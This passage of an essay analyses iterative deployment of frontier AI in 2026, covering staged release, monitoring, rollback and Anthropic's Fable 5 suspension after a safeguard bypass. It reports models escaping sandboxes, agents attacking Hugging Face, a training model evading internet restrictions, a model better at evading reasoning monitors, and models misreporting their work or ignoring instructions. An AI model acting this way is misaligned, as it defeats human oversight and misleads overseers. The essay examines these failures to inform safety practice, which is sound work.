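Nolan (2025) reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI's dangers, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do this. Fortune (2026) reports several lawsuits accusing OpenAI and Altman of negligence and wrongful death, among other things. These are allegations, and they do not establish that a slower release would have prevented the deaths. But they show why it matters who may be harmed while companies learn about a model from its use.

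OpenAI can reply that it starts with small groups and expands access as it learns. That is a good answer for products it releases this way, but a weak one for the unannounced GPT-4o update.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) suggests treating models like new drugs. Companies would continue their research at full speed but have to test each model thoroughly before making it widely available. The comparison also supports releasing in steps, because drug companies normally test a medicine on small groups before larger ones, and regulators keep looking for side effects after approving it. The important difference is that volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking part in one, and someone outside the company decides whether it can proceed.

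The comparison with drugs works less well for the period before release. Drugs mostly endanger the customers who take them, so it makes sense to concentrate on tests before sale. But an unreleased model could break into another company's computers, and METR argues that a powerful model can endanger outsiders as soon as a company has it.

### Some harms cannot be undone

Learning from mistakes works best when the developer can reverse them. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o, but it can't do this for a model whose weights people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, adds that users can bypass their built-in safeguards with further training or cleverly worded prompts.

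Mowshowitz replies by distinguishing open from closed iterative deployment. He argues that a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can responsibly move much faster because it has better options if something goes wrong. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI similarly says that anyone publishing weights should first consider how a malicious user could modify the model.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which is a good reason to release it that way before publishing its weights. OpenAI can shut down a faulty model in a day, but it can't take back instructions the model has already given someone or reverse an attack on a hospital. The objection that some harm can't be undone therefore applies to closed models too when a single failure could do great harm.

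### Companies choose the dates under commercial pressure

A stage is useful only if the company waits long enough to learn something from it. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026. American companies launched or updated at least ten more that month. A cautious rollout can also be a move against a competitor. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened Astra to businesses first so that they could fix weaknesses, while also claiming that the model surpassed Anthropic's best.

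OpenAI's best reply is that it has delayed models. It held back parts of Astra's development for several weeks and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its new safety requirements slow its releases. OpenAI published it the day after launching GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out after about the usual interval for its top models. The delays may have kept the interval from shrinking, but they didn't make it much longer. They also came after the Hugging Face incident, so we can't infer much from them about how long OpenAI would have waited without the incident.

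Commercial interests and safety sometimes align. OpenAI reported in 2022 that customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, which it had developed as safety research, to the original GPT-3. But it also warned that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate, and that taking this time means giving up immediate profit.

### Small steps make staging less useful

Releasing a new model to a small group first may have little benefit if the model is only slightly better than the last, because the public already has nearly the same abilities. This is a reasonable argument against staged release in such cases, and it also supports iterative deployment. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when companies release models very often with minor changes. He doubted that OpenAI would always do this, since some of its systems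 could differ greatly from their predecessors.

Companies could stage releases only for models that introduce a new ability or come close to a dangerous one. They would still have to recognise these models before launch. They couldn't rely on average benchmark gains to do this, because a small average gain can include a large change in one area.

### What GPT-2 is evidence of

OpenAI's 2025 statement cites GPT-2 as an example of the caution the company has since left behind. Miles Brundage says the model's release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, and that none of OpenAI's caution depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

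OpenAI's conduct in 2019 supports him. It continued with its plan even after others had published larger models, to give other developers "a test case of a full staged release process". Altman concedes much of the point in his 2026 essay, where he calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 statement, which presents that worry and iterative deployment as products of opposite views of the world.

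Brundage, the first-listed author of the 2022 lessons, doesn't oppose iterative deployment, but he is concerned about the burden of proof. He thinks OpenAI's account makes caution look alarmist, so that anyone who wants to delay a model needs overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. That evidence will often be missing, since a clean test result provides little information about rare failures. When nobody can show that a model is either safe or dangerous, its release depends on the company's default rule.

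It is fairer to judge OpenAI by what it knew at the time than to count every false alarm as prudence, because then no experience could ever show that a company was too careful. OpenAI didn't know at first how people would use GPT-2, and it released the full model only after looking for misuse. Altman's own essay recommends starting cautiously under uncertainty and relaxing constraints as evidence arrives, which describes OpenAI's approach in 2019 well.

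### How quickly the lessons must arrive

Suppose a company starts using or selling a model with a hidden fault. Let D be the time until somebody discovers the fault and F the time the company then needs to fix it. Let C be the further time it needs to carry the lesson into its other models, through their training, tests or safeguards. Finally, let H be the time from the start until somebody uses a model on which the same fault would do serious harm. Learning from use prevents that harm only if

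D + F + C < H

This condition doesn't depend on the interval between releases. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year and the fault becomes dangerous seven points above the present model. Developers will reach that level in about six months, whether they release six models on the way or only one. Under either schedule, they will be in time if discovering the fault, fixing it and applying the lesson to later models takes four months in total, but too late if it takes eight.

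Frequent releases may make the first failure milder, because with small steps the first model past the danger level will be only slightly past it. Each version also gives people another chance to notice a fault. But the company has less time between releases to change the next model's training, so it may release several more versions with a fault it already knows about.

Discovery also depends on luck. Suppose an undiscovered fault has the same chance of being found each day, D averages 60 days, and the remaining work takes another 60 days. The chance of finishing in time is then 1 − e^(−(H − 60)/60), so halving H from 180 days to 90 more than halves that chance, from 86% to 39%.

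OpenAI's staff quickly caught the long-running model's sandbox escape during limited use, and the company had restored access with new safeguards by about the end of June 2026. OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment. Yet in July other agents got out of the cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in November that the attack showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, which the earlier escape had already suggested. The two failures were not identical, but OpenAI seems to have fixed one system before applying the lesson to the rest of the company.

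When OpenAI released GPT-3, it feared that people would use the model to write long misleading articles, so it limited the length of the model's answers. A pilot study later found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content were the greater risk. It reported this 21 months after opening the API, by which time it had also released Codex and InstructGPT. OpenAI therefore took longer to learn the lesson than the gaps between some of its releases, but it reported no serious harm from the mistake. The models of the time were probably too weak for the mistake to matter much.

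The fast discovery therefore came too late to prevent a serious incident, even though the slow one was early enough. Taking 21 months to learn a lesson would be much more dangerous now. OpenAI first treated a model as having "High" cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 1 September it placed Astra at the "Critical" level, which means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That gave the company about seven months to learn from weaker models.

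OpenAI says it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch in that period. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI clearly applied some lessons from earlier releases, though about one request in 12 still got through. It also restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

Nobody knows H in advance, and a release can change it. Mowshowitz calls the launch of ChatGPT a starting gun and says it greatly increased spending on AI. A release may shorten D, because more people look for faults, but it may also shorten H by speeding up AI development. Delaying only the public release may lengthen D, because fewer people use the model. It may not lengthen H if the company keeps developing stronger models and using them internally. Slowing development and internal use as well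 would lengthen H.

For some faults H may be zero, because the first model that has the fault is already dangerous. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, made a similar argument when he resigned in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his view that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures". The Israeli newspaper Globes reports his concern that after a severe enough failure, there may not be another chance. He pointed out that OpenAI improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but a model in training then got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically.

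Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI's 2025 statement also cites nuclear power as a model for its safeguards, so the two sides share an aim but disagree about whether the company is close to it. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or delays launches when necessary, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. For a fault whose H is zero, this would help only if OpenAI recognised the danger before anyone used the model.

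## What can be done about discoveries that come late?

After training a model, a developer can catch faults or limit their harm by giving the model to a few customers first, watching how people use it after launch, continuing to test it, restricting what it does and, if necessary, withdrawing it. Anthropic and OpenAI used most of these measures in 2026, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

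### Selected users first

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen partners in April 2026 and has restricted each later Mythos model too. In June, it released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems, and released the filtered version, Fable 5, to everyone else the same day. Access has since widened. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that cybersecurity professionals can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı* adds that business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without verification through a tool that scans their code for flaws.

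OpenAI restricted certain functions of GPT-6 Astra. It planned to give the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Early access can also give officials time to examine a model. OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back for this reason at the US government's request, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 as ChatGPT takes on your entire workday*.

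Partners can catch faults that tests missed, but they use the model far less than the public does. In the earlier illustration with 70 invented faults, the developer's 100,000 tests found about 27. If partners then held 100,000 conversations a day for 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's partner stage, the total would rise to about 39, compared with about 47 after one day of public use. At that rate, partners would need 100 days to hold as many conversations as the public holds in a day.

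Partners also find only the faults that their kind of work exposes. Security engineers, for example, rarely ask a model whether to stop taking a medicine. Because Mythos has fewer filters than Fable, Mythos users are also unlikely to discover weaknesses in Fable's filters, which turned out to matter in June.

Limiting access to selected users does not prevent harm a model could do inside the company that developed it. In its overview of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI says it has added alignment tests that can block a model of this kind from internal use.

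### Monitoring after launch

Once a model is public, its developer can look for misuse and misbehaviour in records of its use. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, VKTR reported at the launch. If somebody reports a new way around the safeguards, the company can check whether anyone used it in the past month. Some businesses can't let a supplier keep their data, so Anthropic is testing a version in which the data stays on the customer's own systems, according to Webtekno.

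OpenAI monitors Astra with classifiers (smaller AI systems that sort text into categories) that check the model's reasoning and actions and immediately stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warned customers that the monitoring would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

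False alarms are a problem for any monitor that checks conversations for rare faults. Suppose people hold ten million conversations a day and a serious fault occurs once in a million. A monitor that catches every case but also flags one innocent conversation in 10,000 would flag 10 real cases and about 1,000 false ones each day. Staff would read about 100 records to find each real case. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to dangerous models after release, lists false alarms among the main difficulties, along with the volume of data and attackers who learn to evade the monitor.

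Models may also be getting harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see both the reasoning and the actions. But in the cases that matter most, he expects monitoring of the reasoning to have little value soon, if it has any now.

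A monitor also detects only the kinds of problems its designers anticipated. For example, one built to detect hacking would not have flagged GPT-4o's flattering answers.

### Testing a released model again

A developer can repeat its tests after launch, when people have found better prompts and harnesses. Trying to find the most a model could ever do is increasingly hopeless, so Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get it to do in a given time. Developers need to reassess this because the answer changes as computing gets cheaper and good harnesses spread.

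Outsiders can test released models too. By August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 actions involved Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers were already using both models by August, though some of the tests may have happened before release.

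Repeating old tests can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test for. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried having one model invent tests for another. The inventing model, which they call the scientist, works in a loop:

1. It looks at a random sample of the tasks already in its archive.
2. It proposes a new kind of task and writes code to set and score it. A language model grades answers that code cannot check.
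3. It discards the proposal if it is too similar to earlier ones.
4. The other model attempts the task, and the archive lists the result as an ability if the model consistently succeeds or as a failing if it consistently fails.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o both proposed the tasks and attempted them. In 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks, ranging from Sudoku to legal interpretation, at about 10 cents each. It solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. But when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to replace "dog". About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so it had not run out of new tasks.

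The researchers then surveyed people online to check the results. Participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers, and their marks matched the automated scores fairly well (F1 = 0.86). F1 combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that were reported, and a perfect grader scores 1. The automated scores were slightly too high, and they matched participants' marks least well on tasks that participants rated very difficult.

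That weakness matters because a surprising ability in a frontier model may well show up only on a very difficult task. The tested model also got little help beyond a request to reason step by step, so the method would miss abilities that need an elaborate harness. GPT-4o is unlikely to come up with tests for unfamiliar kinds of ability. A stronger model might, so whenever a new model comes out, developers could use it to repeat the search on their older ones. At 10 cents a task, 5,000 tasks would cost only $500.

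OpenAI's more recent audit of replayed conversations is better suited to finding faults in ordinary use, but invented tasks can test uses that customers haven't tried yet.

### Restriction, rollback and withdrawal

A developer that discovers a serious problem has to decide how much to switch off. O'Brien and colleagues sort the options into five groups. Developers have used at least one option from each group, although not always on a released model.

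| Kind of restriction | Examples in the framework | A case |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Blocking some users, or keeping access for an approved list | Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to approved American organisations before Fable 5 came back |
| By amount of use | Caps on prompts, users or applications | Microsoft limited Bing's users to 50 turns a day in February 2023, before the framework came out |
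| By capability or feature | Filtering outputs, resetting sessions, limiting autonomy | Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| By purpose | Banning high-stakes uses, limiting the use of tools | OpenAI cut off internet access for models in training |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, cutting its power, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent review | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 |

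Developers have to do much of the work before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues want them to decide in advance who can order a restriction, what would trigger one, and which system customers would use instead. They also want contracts to allow developers to restrict a model, so that customers know this can happen.

Rollback is less drastic than withdrawal, but it requires a safe earlier version. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o. A rollback would not have helped if the fault had been in every version for years, like GPT-3's inability to repeat certain strings.

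A model gets harder to withdraw as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals or power companies relied on. A company that acts alone also risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

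### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers passed risky requests, such as some on cybersecurity and biology, to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. Before the launch, it had offered outsiders rewards for getting past the safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

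Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House on Thursday, two days after the launch. It is unclear whether Amazon had been testing the model on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico report that the government had asked for Amazon's views.

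NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. A note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence, according to Cyber Security News.

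Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic said the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 pm. The error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8, the kind of fallback O'Brien and colleagues had recommended.

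Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because they limit who can obtain a technology, and an American could have used the same bypass. They led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart. It did know who the Mythos 5 users were, and on 26 June the government let some of them use it again, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

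Anthropic considers the bypass minor, arguing that it reached only requests in the safety margin and gave attackers no ability they didn't already have. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could also produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been on sale since the previous autumn.

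The government said it feared that hostile actors would get past the safeguards and misuse the model. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). NDTV quotes a White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." Semafor reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China of using the same bypass, but it is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

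Anthropic's argument about this particular bypass is fairly strong, because it rests on a specific claim about what named models can do. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to lose, and outsiders couldn't repeat it without Amazon's report. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published its order either. Officials also objected to how Anthropic responded to their warning, a separate issue from how much the bypass added. They had about a day to judge whether a weakness that outsiders had found so quickly was a sign of larger ones.

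Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed both were extremely strong.

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. However, Anthropic says that any answer that gets through may be too vague to help the attacker, and a long series of blocked requests should also be easy for a monitor to spot.

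Anthropic closed the reported gap in under three weeks, but the repair made the model less useful because the new classifier blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company was still reducing these false alarms months later. It changed its safeguards again with Fable 5.1 in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, the filters triggered about 55% less often than Fable 5.1's. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

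**A severity scale for bypasses.** Before the dispute, nobody had agreed how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a bypass by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain the technique.

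On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first two criteria. Its score on the last is less certain, because Amazon's researchers had found the bypass by the third day, although they were experts. A shared scale should shorten such arguments, but a developer and a government could still give different scores, and the proposal doesn't settle who would decide between them. Anthropic has also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

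### What laws and company policies require

Companies and lawmakers have tried to make some of these decisions in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies in December 2025. Nine specified when or how often the company would test its models, and such schedules typically include tests after release. Nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight for stopping development.

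The table quotes the conditions that trigger stronger measures in three of these policies, along with related passages from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. Companies revise their policies often, so the wording may have changed.

| Document | Wording | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm" | Effective safeguards before release |
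| OpenAI, "Critical" level | Capabilities that "present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector for severe harm" | Safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic, first weapons threshold | The ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons such as biological ones | Stronger safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind | Levels at which models without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" | Each level marks a point where the model needs safeguards |
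| EU Code, Measure 4.1 | Measurable risk tiers, with "at least one systemic risk tier that has not been reached by the model" | Signatories must define the tiers for each major risk they identify |
| California Senate Bill 53 | Thresholds for whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it |

These triggers mostly concern what a model can do. If a test after release revealed a dangerous new ability, the company would know from the triggers that it needed stronger safeguards. They would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, which was about a failed safeguard, because Anthropic already knew what the model could do. They also wouldn't cover most unwanted behaviour, such as flattery. The EU Code does more after launch because it requires developers to keep monitoring their models, as Goemans and colleagues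 note.

Developers can also correct what they published at launch. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model. OpenAI explained which tests it had built after training and how one important test related to training and to the Hugging Face attack. It added that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. The correction is useful because Astra's perfect scores had featured prominently before launch, but many people will have read only the first version.

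### Pauses and calls to slow down

A company can also stop training when it discovers that its methods are unsafe. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its alignment standards. A large training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought.

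Despite these changes, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September, and the company paused again. It resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This fix is stronger because it doesn't depend on a model complying with a restriction, but it may be hard to maintain, since customers want models that can use the internet well.

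Some people want the whole industry to slow down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate their pace and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed unilaterally to outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise requires a company to release fewer models. Coordination could lead to fewer releases, but each company has a reason to wait for the others. In the same month, two US lawmakers introduced a bill to pause AI development, but Semafor described it as largely symbolic.

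OpenAI has given up at least one important release. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Bloomberg reports that the model was not good enough at doing only what it was authorised to do or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*, citing France 24, says more bluntly that the model often ignored instructions.

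OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, delayed its next top model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on the planned date. But OpenAI kept releasing other models. The day after announcing the decision, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" for several kinds of work. GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October.

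Other companies did not slow down either. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 after a shorter gap than the one before Fable 5.1, and Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Work on these models probably began well before the September proposals, so any effect may not be visible yet.

The extra weeks did not solve all of OpenAI's problems with Astra. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, though the two faults may not be the same. OpenAI's tests found the later fault before launch, and the company released the model anyway and disclosed the fault.
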